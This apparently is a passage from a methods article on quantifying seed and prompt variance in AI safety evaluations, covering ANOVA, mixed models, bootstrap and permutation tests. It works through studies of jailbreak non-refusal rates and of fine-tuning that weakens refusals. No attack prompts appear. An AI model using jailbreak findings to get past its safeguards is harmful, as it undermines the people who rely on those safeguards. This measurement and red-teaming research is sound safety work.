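V_prompt  = sum over i of (prompt[i] - mean)^2 / (N - 1)
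R         = sum over s and i of
            (cell[s,i] - checkpoint[s] - prompt[i] + mean)^2
            / ((S - 1) * (N - 1))
W         = sample variance of the K verdicts in a cell,
            averaged over cells (needs K of at least 2)

A = V_seed - R/N
B = V_prompt - R/S
C = R - W/K
E = W

Var(average) = V_seed/S + V_prompt/N - R/(S*N)
```

*R* measures what remains in the cells after removing the checkpoint and prompt averages, and its expected value is *C* + *E*/*K*. In the worked example, it would be about 0.0691. The five checkpoints' scores would have a variance of about 0.00107, and subtracting 0.0691/400 gives *A* = 0.0009. In the last line of the code, the first two terms are the seed and prompt bootstrap variances, and the third removes the variance included in both.

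*Brittlebench* (2026) covers a related case, with reworded versions of each test question in place of retrained models. It shows that analysis of variance estimates the same quantities as the split into expected variances that Wang used for data and prediction noise.

With one response per cell, the evaluator cannot calculate *W* and so cannot separate *C* from *E*. For the same reason, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which had 16 models rate classroom transcripts under three prompting strategies, reported its highest-order interaction and the residual noise as one number. Combining them does not affect the standard error of the average, which depends only on *V_seed*, *V_prompt* and *R*. It matters when deciding whether to collect more responses per cell, which would reduce the decoding noise but not the interaction.

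Subtraction can also produce a negative estimate, although a variance can't be negative. The estimate of *A* falls below zero when the checkpoints' scores are closer together than interaction and decoding noise alone would typically make them. The seed variance is then too small for this table to detect, but it may still be above zero. If *A* were zero and the noise followed a bell curve, five checkpoints would give a negative estimate about 59% of the time. With the example's *A* of 0.0009, they would do so about 4% of the time. An evaluator can report a negative estimate as zero for one test, but should keep negative values when averaging estimates over many tests, because replacing them with zeros would push the average up.

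Positive estimates from a few checkpoints are imprecise too. With five checkpoints, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of their scores runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

### Jordan's result on image classifiers

Differences between retrained models can be large on a fixed test and almost disappear on new data. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the most accurate network beat the least accurate by 1.4 points.

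Jordan then scored every network separately on two halves of the test set. The best network on one half was no better than average on the other, and the top quarter of networks on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. Picking the seeds with the highest scores had selected networks that suited particular images but were no better at classifying images in general.

The explanation assumes what Jordan calls independent errors, meaning that across training runs, whether a network gets one test image wrong is uncorrelated with whether it gets any other wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the errors were independent, 21.97% should have got both right, and 21.83% did. When errors are independent, retraining changes which images a network misses but hardly changes how many it would miss in a very large test.

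The assumption also predicts how much the scores vary on a finite test. If a share *ε* of the training runs misclassifies an image, that image's result has variance *ε*(1 − *ε*), and the score on *n* images has variance equal to the sum of these divided by *n*². The prediction matched the observed spread for networks trained for 64 passes through the data. For networks trained for only four passes, the predicted standard deviation was 0.22 points and the observed one was 0.56, so those networks differed in quality.

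Jordan turns the gap between observed and predicted variance into an estimate of the variance on the whole distribution that the test images came from:

*n*/(*n* − 1) × (variance of scores − sum of per-image variances/*n*²)

This is algebraically the same as the estimate of *A* above, *V_seed* − *R*/*N*. After 64 passes, the standard deviation on the full distribution was 0.033 points. In the crossed table's notation, *A* accounts for about 5% of the variance between runs, and nearly all the rest is *C*/*N*. So on average, about 5% of a network's lead on this test would carry over to new images. In the worked example with 400 prompts, about 84% of a checkpoint's lead would carry over to new prompts.

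*A* can change a lot with little effect on the raw spread of scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance on the full distribution rose fivefold.

Jordan also shows why the test-set spread is unavoidable for well-behaved classifiers, meaning that if, for example, 30% of the trained networks call a group of images cats, typically about 30% of those images are cats. For tasks with two classes, this property implies a test-set variance of roughly the error rate divided by 2*n*, and this formula closely matched the results on 511 such tasks. The formula cannot apply to a test made up only of harmful prompts, because every checkpoint would then have to refuse every prompt for the property to hold.

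The result has two exceptions that matter for safety tests. The first is unstable training, which affected the larger of two BERT models that Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's standard deviation fell from 0.80 points on the test set to an estimated 0.21 on the distribution, but the larger model's fell only from 2.24 to 2.08. The second exception is test data that differ from the training data. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the variance on three sets of unusual images was at least six times that on ordinary test images. Jailbreak prompts are often deliberately unlike the requests in a model's training data, so the evaluator has no reason to assume that seed variance will vanish on a larger set of them.

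### Later tests on language models

Later work on language models has mostly found differences between seeds that larger test sets do not remove. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-transcribing language model with six seeds. Word error rates differed across seeds by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data and by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection, which fits Jordan's exception for unfamiliar data.

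They also enlarged one test, which scored each model by its error rate for the worst-served accent divided by its rate for the best-served one. Going from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely moved, from 1.273 to 1.219. If the spread between seeds had come from the choice of recordings, it would have shrunk along with the interval. The finding is less about accents than it may seem, because the ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, and some seeds produced models that transcribed the unfamiliar recordings worse.

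A study of Greek reasoning suggests how a training seed can cause correlated errors across questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration with three seeds and tested it on 1,000 questions at temperature 0. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, while they estimated the sampling error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points. In the low-scoring run, accuracy collapsed on logic questions, which asked the model to label statements as true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" more often. A shift like this changes many answers in the same direction, so a larger test would not average it away. A general change in how readily a model refuses would have the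 same effect on a safety score.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety. The researchers gave 75 small base models the same safety training with two seeds each, then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The average non-refusal rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs on the same data and 2.1 points between safety-training seeds. Decoding noise contributed 0.15 points.

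The prompt set is large enough to rule out interaction as the main cause. A rate between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so independent interactions on 3,212 prompts could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points. The true limit is somewhat higher, because 1,212 of the prompts reuse 91 jailbreak templates, and a template may work better on the model from one pretraining run than on the model from another.

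Pretraining seeds and safety-training seeds also have different effects. The correlation between two checkpoints' rates across the prompts, corrected for decoding noise, is roughly *B*/(*B* + *C*). Chang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.811 for different pretraining runs on the same data, so interaction made up about 19% of the variance between prompts, compared with 25% in the worked example. The correlation was 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the safety-training seed. Retraining the safety stage therefore barely changed the ranking of the prompts but moved the average rate up or down, nearly the opposite of what Jordan found for images. All these models have at most 1 billion parameters, so the balance could differ in larger ones.

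When training has several stages, rerunning one stage at a time can split *A* further. *GSLM2* (2026) did this for models that generate speech, which first learn to encode sound and then learn to predict it. Pretraining the encoder accounted for 67% to 98% of the total variance, depending on the benchmark, so rerunning only the last stage would have missed most of the variation.

Developers who can train only one model can use the fluctuation in its scores near the end of training as a partial substitute for repeated runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten language models that differed in their initial weights and ten that differed in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also tended to have scores that fluctuated more between the last few saved versions of a single run (*R*² = 0.82 and 0.86). The fluctuations can therefore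 indicate which benchmarks are sensitive to the seed, but they don't measure *A*, because every score comes from a fixed set of questions and the variation includes *C*/*N*.

### Mixed models

A mixed model is a regression that estimates all the components together. In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the crossed table becomes

```
verdict ~ 1 + (1 | checkpoint) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | checkpoint:prompt)
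```

The variances of the terms in brackets correspond to *A*, *B* and *C*, and the residual is *E*. With one response per cell, the evaluator must leave out the last term. On a complete table, the standard fitting method gives the same answers as the subtractions above, unless a subtraction gives a negative number, in which case the method returns zero. Mixed models are most useful when some cells are empty or have fewer responses than others, because the subtraction formulas assume a complete table.

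Messing fits a model of this kind to safety evaluations, with terms for test items, prompt wordings and judges, then divides each variance by the number of draws, as in the crossed formula. In that analysis, scores varied a lot between repeated calls on single items, but this variation contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. Messing treats the choice of model as fixed because evaluators usually pick models deliberately and don't want to generalise to others. Estimating seed variance instead requires treating the checkpoints as random draws from a recipe, as the code above does.

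A generalised linear mixed model, which adds effects on the log-odds scale, suits verdicts of 0 and 1 better. The same shift in log-odds between checkpoints changes the refusal probability much more for a borderline prompt than for one that nearly every checkpoint refuses. The subtraction method would count this difference as interaction. NIST used models of this kind to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than from simple averages. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check with the fitted model. The model's variances are on the log-odds scale, so the evaluator has to convert them before comparing them with *A*, *B* and *C*.

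*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a Bayesian approach. Its models pull the estimates for small groups of results towards those of similar groups, which keeps the estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points. The user must state in advance which values of each variance are plausible. Five checkpoints provide so little information about *A* that this choice can noticeably change the width of the interval, so it is worth refitting the model with a different choice.

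## One interval for both prompts and seeds

The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues estimates a recipe's average score on similar prompts by resampling the rows and columns of the crossed table together.

```
score[i,s] = average verdict on checkpoint s's responses to prompt i
estimate   = average of the whole table

repeat 10,000 times:
    rows = N prompt numbers drawn from 1 to N, with replacement
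    cols = S checkpoint numbers drawn from 1 to S, with replacement
    save the average of score[i,s] over all i in rows and s in cols

standard error = standard deviation of the saved averages
95% interval   = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved averages
```

Every replicate is a table of the original size, with some rows and columns repeated and others missing. All the checkpoints in a replicate must share the same draw of prompts. If the code draws new prompts for each checkpoint, a hard set for one checkpoint tends to offset an easy set for another, and most of the prompt variance disappears from the estimate. In the earlier example with five checkpoints and 400 prompts, this mistake gives an expected standard error of 1.58 percentage points instead of the true 2.10.

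Sellam and colleagues prove that, with many seeds and many test examples, the resampled averages spread around the observed average in the same way as the observed average would spread around θ, the recipe's true score, if someone repeated the whole study. The proof gives no guarantee for a study with only five checkpoints, however many prompts the test contains. It assumes that the seeds and the examples are independent random draws, that their numbers grow in a fixed proportion, and that the score is an average of results with finite variance, which verdicts between 0 and 1 always have. Sellam and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the method also works for other scores that behave like averages in large samples, such as calibration error.

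### Comparing two recipes

When researchers apply an intervention to existing checkpoints, each treated model can be paired with the untreated model from the same pretraining run. Each bootstrap replicate then uses the same sampled seeds and examples for both arms and records the difference between their averages, so random variation shared by both arms cancels out. Suppose the checkpoints' rates have a standard deviation of 3 points in each arm and a correlation of 0.8 within pairs. With five pairs, the seeds contribute 0.85 points to the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.90 points if the arms were uncorrelated.

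If the two arms come from separate training runs, the design is unpaired. Each replicate still uses one set of examples for both arms but draws seeds separately for each arm. This assumes that seed errors in the two arms are uncorrelated. The interval will be too wide if they are positively correlated and too narrow if they are negatively correlated, though Sellam and colleagues consider negative correlation unlikely.

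Sometimes the baseline is a single number, such as a human score or the result of one published model, so the evaluator can only compute an interval for the new recipe and check where the baseline falls relative to it. For example, Sellam and colleagues estimated that their BERT models beat Google's original copy by 1.9 to 2.9 points on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. This result applies to that one copy, not to the recipe Google used to train it.

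Sellam and colleagues' main example is gender bias in models that work out which person a pronoun refers to. The test, Winogender, has 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between a model's tendency to link each occupation with one gender and the actual share of men and women in that job, so a lower score means less bias. They tried to reduce it by training on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns.

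Each of the 25 MultiBERTs first received some extra training on the altered text. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261. Scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from about 0 to 0.4 after it, so the two ranges overlapped. But most checkpoints scored lower after the training than before, and the paired analysis gave a *p*-value of 0.001, meaning the share of replicates in which the difference has the wrong sign.

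They then trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start, to see whether this reduced bias further. These models scored 0.192 on average, compared with 0.256 for the models that had only the extra training. The strength of the evidence for this improvement depends on what the bootstrap resamples.

| Resampled in each replicate | *p*-value | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 | New training runs, the same 60 occupations |
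| Occupations only | 0.053 | The same 50 checkpoints, similar occupations |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 | New training runs, similar occupations |

A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear improvement. That conclusion would have been fair for these 60 occupations, but the data do not establish that the gain extends to others.

The opposite omission, resampling only the test units, can make an effect look real. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on home sensor data using five seeds, and measured how much information the models kept about changes in behaviour as the training records grew longer. In one comparison across households, the estimated change was +0.0037. Averaging the five seeds first and resampling only households gave a 95% interval from +0.0004 to +0.0075. Resampling both households and seeds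 gave one from −0.0031 to +0.0128, which includes zero, so they reported no effect.

Resampling the seeds more than doubled the width of that interval, although Mahmood and colleagues found that leaving them out usually narrowed intervals by only about a fifth. The larger effects in the study had intervals that excluded zero even with the seeds resampled. One decline of 0.0211, for example, had an interval from 0.0101 to 0.0337.

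Ferrer and colleagues describe another way to combine the two sources. They bootstrap the test set separately for each seed, pool all the resampled scores, and take percentiles of the pool. In the worked example, the pooled scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, because each comes from a single checkpoint. The interval shows roughly where the score of one training run might fall. It is much wider than an interval for the recipe's average, and training more seeds does not narrow it.

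### Several safety-training runs per pretraining run

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers often train a few base models and then run the safety training several times on each. Checkpoints from the same base model are not independent, because they share the random variation from its pretraining. For such nested seeds, Sellam and colleagues resample only the pretraining runs. Each time a bootstrap replicate draws a pretraining run, it uses the average score of all the later runs that started from that run.

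Treating checkpoints that share a base model as independent can make the standard error much too small. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, the standard deviation was 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between safety-training seeds. With those values, five pretraining runs with two safety-training runs each give a standard error of √(2.7²/5 + 2.1²/10), or 1.38 points, before adding any error from the prompts. Treating the ten checkpoints as independent would give about 1.04 points. More safety-training runs on the same five base models could not reduce the standard error below 1.21 points.

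*Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) compared six ways of resampling grouped data and found that drawing groups and then drawing again within each one gives too large a variance for an average. Here the groups are pretraining runs, and the second draw would be of the safety-training runs within each. Each pretraining run's average already contains the variation among its safety-training runs, so a second draw counts most of that variation again. Drawing whole pretraining runs understates the variance only by the factor (*b* − 1)/*b*, where *b* is the number of pretraining runs.

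Sellam and colleagues checked that pretraining mattered in their nested data, which had five pronoun models trained on each of 25 BERT checkpoints. The checkpoints' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11. Averages for random groups of five pronoun models, drawn without regard to checkpoint, had a standard deviation of only 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining.

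If a developer will always start from the same base model, that model is a fixed part of the recipe, and the safety-training runs are the units to resample. The interval then applies only to new safety-training runs on that base model.

### Why the two-way bootstrap overcounts interaction

A two-way bootstrap weights each cell of the table by the number of times it drew the cell's prompt multiplied by the number of times it drew the cell's checkpoint. If a replicate draws a prompt twice and a checkpoint twice, their shared cell counts four times. Each count has a mean of 1 and a variance close to 1, so its average square is close to 2. The average square of the product is therefore close to 2 × 2 = 4, and its variance is close to 4 − 1 = 3. In an ordinary bootstrap, the variance of a cell's weight is about 1. The two-way bootstrap therefore counts the variance specific to single cells, which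 comes from the prompt-by-seed interaction and decoding noise, about three times.

McCullagh derived the exact expected variance for a complete table. With few checkpoints, the overcount is smaller than three, and the seed term is multiplied by (*S* − 1)/*S*, as it is in a seed bootstrap. The table gives the result for the five checkpoints and 400 prompts, in squared percentage points.

| Source | True variance | Two-way bootstrap | Ratio |
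|---|---|---|---|
| Seed effect | 1.80 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Prompt effect | 2.25 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Interaction and decoding noise | 0.35 | 0.90 | 2.60 |
| Sum | 4.40 | 4.58 | 1.04 |
| Standard error | 2.10 points | 2.14 points | 1.02 |

The two errors nearly cancel here, partly by luck, so the standard error is only 2% too large. The seed error would dominate if the checkpoints differed more, and the overcount would dominate if almost all the variation were interaction and noise. In that second case, the standard error would be 61% too large with five checkpoints and up to 73% too large with many.

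The overcount affects paired comparisons most, because subtracting one arm from the other removes much of the seed and prompt effects but leaves the interaction. Adding a third crossed factor, such as the judge, makes the overcount worse, since the product of three such counts has a variance of up to 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 7. Still, Owen and Eckles describe the method as usually only mildly conservative, meaning its intervals tend to be slightly too wide.

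The overcount probably affected the gender-bias result. If the resampled differences roughly follow a bell curve, the *p*-values of 0.005, 0.053 and 0.132 correspond to standard errors of about 0.027, 0.041 and 0.057. The first two errors, if independent, would combine to only 0.050, which is less than the third. The *p*-value of 0.132 is therefore probably somewhat too high, although the bias score is a correlation, so the theory for averages applies only approximately.

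No scheme that resamples rows and columns without using the results to choose cells can give the right variance in every case, even with unlimited data. McCullagh proved that such a scheme's variance for the average can never be negative. But any accurate estimate of the same quadratic form has to subtract the interaction, as the analysis of variance does, and for some tables that estimate is negative.

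This is consistent with the theorem of Sellam and colleagues, because the interaction term *C*/(*SN*) shrinks faster than the seed term *A*/*S* and the prompt term *B*/*N* as the table grows. Counting it three times therefore soon makes a negligible difference. But if the table has no seed or prompt effects, the estimated variance remains three times too large.

For an average over a complete table, the simplest remedy is to use the variance formula from the analysis of variance, which has neither error. For other scores, such as a ratio of two rates, an evaluator can run three bootstraps and combine them:

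```
P = variance from resampling prompts only
Q = variance from resampling checkpoints only
W = variance from resampling both
X = W - P - Q

Var(score) = P + (Q - X) * S/(S - 1)
```

*X* is the extra variance that appears only when the bootstrap resamples both prompts and seeds. In the worked example, it would be about 0.28, and the corrected standard error would be 2.10 points. Because *X* is a small difference between larger numbers, estimating it well takes about 100,000 replicates. The result can be negative, and it is approximate for scores that are not averages.

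Owen, who calls the two-way method the pigeonhole bootstrap, suggests another correction: subtracting twice the variance obtained by resampling individual cells. This suits tables like the Netflix ratings, where most customers have rated few of the films. A safety test usually has a result for every prompt on every checkpoint, so the subtraction removes prompt and seed variance that the bootstrap did not overcount. In the worked example, it would reduce the standard error to 1.73 points.

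### When there are only three or five seeds

Most studies have far fewer than 25 checkpoints, and running more bootstrap replicates cannot make up for the shortage. Resampling three checkpoints with replacement can produce only ten different combinations, even over a million replicates. By contrast, Owen needed only ten replicates to show that Netflix customers rated films slightly higher on Sundays than on Tuesdays, because each replicate drew from 480,189 customers and 17,770 films.

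If an evaluator resamples three checkpoints and keeps the prompts fixed, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely draws. One of them, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest-scoring checkpoint three times. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% percentile interval cuts off at each end, so the interval starts at the lowest score, and for the same reason it ends at the highest. The interval misses the median of the seed distribution whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time. The "95%" interval therefore covers the median only 75% of the time.

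The usual correction for small samples is a *t* interval, which takes the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple is larger when there are fewer observations, to allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the percentile interval lacks this allowance and uses a standard deviation that is slightly too small. The table compares the two intervals for checkpoint scores that follow a bell curve.

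| Checkpoints | Multiplier in the *t* interval | Approximate multiplier in the percentile interval | Approximate coverage of the percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.60 | 75% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.70 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.86 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.91 | 93% |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 with its three seeds. The percentile interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, 68.7 to 76.4. The *t* interval, 62.9 to 84.7, is nearly three times as wide and better reflects what three runs can establish, but it assumes a normal distribution, and seed scores can be skewed.

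*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* also mentions an expanded percentile interval, which uses more extreme percentiles to compensate for small samples. This adjustment is not enough for three seeds, because no resampled average is ever below the lowest score or above the highest. Even the full range of five scores covers the true median only 93.75% of the time.

These *t* intervals treat the prompts as fixed. If the interval also has to cover new prompts, only part of the variance depends on the small number of checkpoints, and a multiplier of 2.78 for five checkpoints is larger than necessary. A standard approximation, due to Satterthwaite, finds a suitable value in between. It calculates the degrees of freedom, the number that determines the *t* multiplier, from the quantities in the analysis of variance:

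df = Var(average)² / [(*V_seed*/*S*)²/(*S* − 1) + (*V_prompt*/*N*)²/(*N* − 1) + (*R*/(*SN*))²/((*S* − 1)(*N* − 1))]

In the worked example, *V_seed*/*S* is 2.15 squared points, *V_prompt*/*N* is 2.60 and *R*/(*SN*) is 0.35. The formula gives about 16.5 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.11.

| Interval in the worked example | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five seeds, same prompts, percentile | 2.6 points | 17.4% to 22.6% |
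| Five seeds, same prompts, *t* | 4.1 | 15.9% to 24.1% |
| Five seeds, new prompts, *t* with 16.5 degrees of freedom | 4.4 | 15.6% to 24.4% |
| Five seeds, new prompts, *t* with 4 degrees of freedom | 5.8 | 14.2% to 25.8% |

With three checkpoints and the same 400 prompts, the formula would give about 5.3 degrees of freedom and a half-width of 6.1 points. The calculation relies on estimated variances, so the interval can be too narrow if the three checkpoints happen to score almost the same. Using *S* − 1 degrees of freedom is the cautious alternative.

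### Permutation tests on whole runs

A permutation test can compare two recipes without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. In a paired design, if the intervention had no effect, each pair's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The evaluator computes the average difference for every possible combination of signs, and the *p*-value is the share of combinations that give an average at least as extreme as the observed one. With unpaired runs, the evaluator instead reassigns the recipe labels among the checkpoints in every possible way.

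All of a checkpoint's verdicts must stay together, as in a seed bootstrap. The prompts stay fixed, so the test shows whether the recipes differ on this set of prompts.

With few runs there are few combinations of signs, which limits how small the *p*-value can be. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32, so even if the intervention helped in all five, the two-sided *p*-value would be 2/32, or 0.0625.

| Runs per recipe | Smallest two-sided *p*-value, paired | Smallest two-sided *p*-value, unpaired |
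|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

Mahmood and colleagues note that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a related method, has the same limit of 0.0625, so they base their conclusions on bootstrap intervals instead. Those intervals can exclude zero with five seeds, but only because they rely on an approximation that is poor for so few seeds.

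The Multi-Bootstrap can give a much smaller *p*-value than a permutation test could on the same seeds. Sellam and colleagues tested whether doubling the length of pretraining improved BERT, using the five seeds for which they had saved checkpoints at both lengths. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose by 0.7 points and the Multi-Bootstrap gave a one-sided *p*-value below 0.001. The smallest *p*-value a permutation test on five pairs could have given is 1/32, or 0.031. If all five seeds improve, every resample of the seeds also shows an improvement, so the bootstrap *p*-value does not reflect the possibility that a sixth seed might have got worse. The improvement may well be real, but five seeds cannot provide evidence that strong without further assumptions.

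A *t* test makes such an assumption explicitly. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026), a study of methods that show which parts of an image a model relied on, reports one result from 35 training runs as *t*(4) = −7.49, *p* = 0.0017. The 4 is the number of degrees of freedom, which for a simple *t* test means five independent units. Counting all 35 runs as independent would have given many more degrees of freedom. The *p*-value is far below 0.0625 because the *t* test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, so it can use their size and consistency as well as their signs. Five values are too few to check that assumption.

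### Which method to use

The table shows which method to use for a given number of independent training runs. If the seeds are nested, only the pretraining runs count toward that number.

| Runs per recipe | Interval for the recipe's average | Comparison of two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; a prompt bootstrap covers only that checkpoint | Covers only the two checkpoints |
| 2 | List both scores; the *t* multiplier is 12.7 | List all the scores |
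| 3 to 19 | Corrected variance with a *t* multiplier | *t* interval for the difference, plus a permutation test from six pairs or four unpaired runs per recipe |
| 20 or more | Two-way bootstrap with percentiles | Two-way bootstrap, paired or unpaired |

The boundary at 20 runs is a matter of judgement, since the percentile interval improves gradually and still covers slightly less than 95% at 20. With 20 or more runs, the corrected variance with a *t* multiplier also works well for a plain average, so the two-way bootstrap is most useful for scores with no simple variance formula, such as the correlation in the gender-bias test. With fewer than ten runs, the evaluator should also list each run's score so that readers can see whether one unusual run accounts for most of the spread.

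## How far safety scores move when a model is retrained

The larger the seed variance, the more it matters to correct for it, and measuring it requires repeated training runs. The published measurements come from small open models. Retraining these models typically moves a safety score by a few percentage points, about as much as redrawing the prompts in a test that has a few hundred. Verdicts on individual prompts change much more than the average score does.

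### Five fine-tuning runs per setting

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on data for a particular use, which can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured how much this damage depends on the training seed. It fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of 14,624 ordinary instructions with answers, called Dolly and Alpaca, using five different seeds for each combination of model and collection. Ten more runs trained the Llama model on answers it had written itself. The study saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 150. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so each setting has only five independent runs.

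The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The score was the share of requests that the model fulfilled. The most extreme case was the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, where the score ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

The binomial standard error for a rate near 77% on 440 prompts is 2.0 points. To compare the nine-point range between runs with that figure, we first need to convert it to a standard deviation. Five draws from a normal distribution have an average range of 2.3 standard deviations, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points between runs.

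Part of this spread could be decoding noise, because the study sampled these responses at temperature 0.7. With the prediction variance of 0.04 used in the earlier examples, decoding alone would give five models an average range of about 2 points. The choice of prompts also adds some spread, but only through the prompt-by-seed interaction, because all five models answered the same prompts.

If interaction and decoding noise made up the entire binomial variance, which is the most they could contribute, the average range would be 4.6 points. A nine-point range would then occur about 1% of the time in any one setting, and this was the widest range among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, so it doesn't strictly rule out noise. Under more realistic assumptions, such as the variances in the worked example, a nine-point range would be almost impossible unless a seed effect moved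 many prompts in the same direction. But because this is the most extreme case, it overstates the typical effect.

Fine-tuning on either dataset raised the harmfulness score in every setting, so the study's main finding did not depend on the seed. The study also found that the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but this finding was less secure because the two ranges overlapped considerably. A researcher who had trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

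### 150 models from 25 sets of pretraining data

Chang and colleagues designed their jailbreak study to separate the variation due to the pretraining data, the pretraining run and the safety-training seed. They used 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset. The three runs differ only in their seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The team then safety-trained each base model with two seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. All 150 resulting models answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

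After a correction for errors by the automated judge, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models in the average non-refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 70% for the data, 16% to 59% for the run and 11% to 37% for the seed. These shares also depend on the judge and the prompts.

| Prompts and judge | Pretraining data | Pretraining run | Safety-training seed |
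|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, main judge | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Jailbreak prompts, second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Benign prompts, main judge | 12% | 72% | 16% |

The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether data or chance has more effect on how often these models comply with jailbreaks. In all three rows, though, chance accounts for about half the variance or more.

A recipe here is one pretraining dataset plus the shared safety training. On the main judge's uncorrected scale, estimating a recipe's average rate from a single model gives a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pretraining runs with one safety-training run each would reduce this to 1.99 points, while using four safety-training runs on a single base model would reduce it only to 2.93.

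An interval from the prompt bootstrap would miss most of this error. For the models pretrained on the main dataset, non-refusal rates have a variance of 0.122 across prompts, so resampling 3,212 independent prompts would give a standard error of 0.62 points. The resulting 95% interval of about ±1.2 points would contain the recipe's average only about 27% of the time. On a more typical test with 400 prompts and one response to each, the prompt bootstrap would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, still below 3.44.

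An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the differences between the recipes themselves, whose averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When a researcher trains one model on each of two datasets to see which is safer, the noise is about as large as the difference under study. If the noise and the true differences are both normally distributed with equal standard deviations, one such comparison in four will rank the datasets in the wrong order.

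The observed share was close to this. Chang and colleagues compared every model with every model from the other recipes, and in 23.4% of comparisons the order was the opposite of that given by the recipes' six-model averages. The true error rate is probably slightly higher, because each average includes the model being compared. When the averages differed by at least 2 points, 14.8% of comparisons still gave the wrong order.

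### Which prompts a model refuses

The correlation between two models' non-refusal rates across the prompts shows how retraining affects responses to individual prompts. Chang and colleagues corrected these correlations for decoding noise, which they estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered and even-numbered responses.

The correlation between the old and new models' scores across prompts ignores differences in their averages. If retraining made a model more permissive by the same number of points on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1. It falls below 1 only when scores move by different amounts or in different directions on different prompts, which is called the prompt-by-seed interaction.

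The table converts each correlation into a typical gap, using the variance between prompts on the main dataset. The gap is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' rates on one prompt, after subtracting the difference between their averages.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Typical gap on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 6 points |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 21 points |
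| Neither | 0.779 | 23 points |

Two models pretrained on the same data with different seeds typically differ by about 21 points on any one prompt and by about 5 points in their average scores. Changing the data as well adds little. Sharing a pretraining run raises the correlation by 0.173, which is 5.4 times the gain from sharing the data. So the data may strongly affect how often a model complies, but they have much less effect on which prompts it complies with.

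Much of the difference between runs lies in particular combinations of jailbreak template and request, not just in some templates working better on some models. For each model, the researchers estimated the effect of each template and each request on the 1,212 prompts that combine the two, then subtracted both effects. The remainders correlated at about 0.95 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only about 0.42 between models from different runs on the same data.

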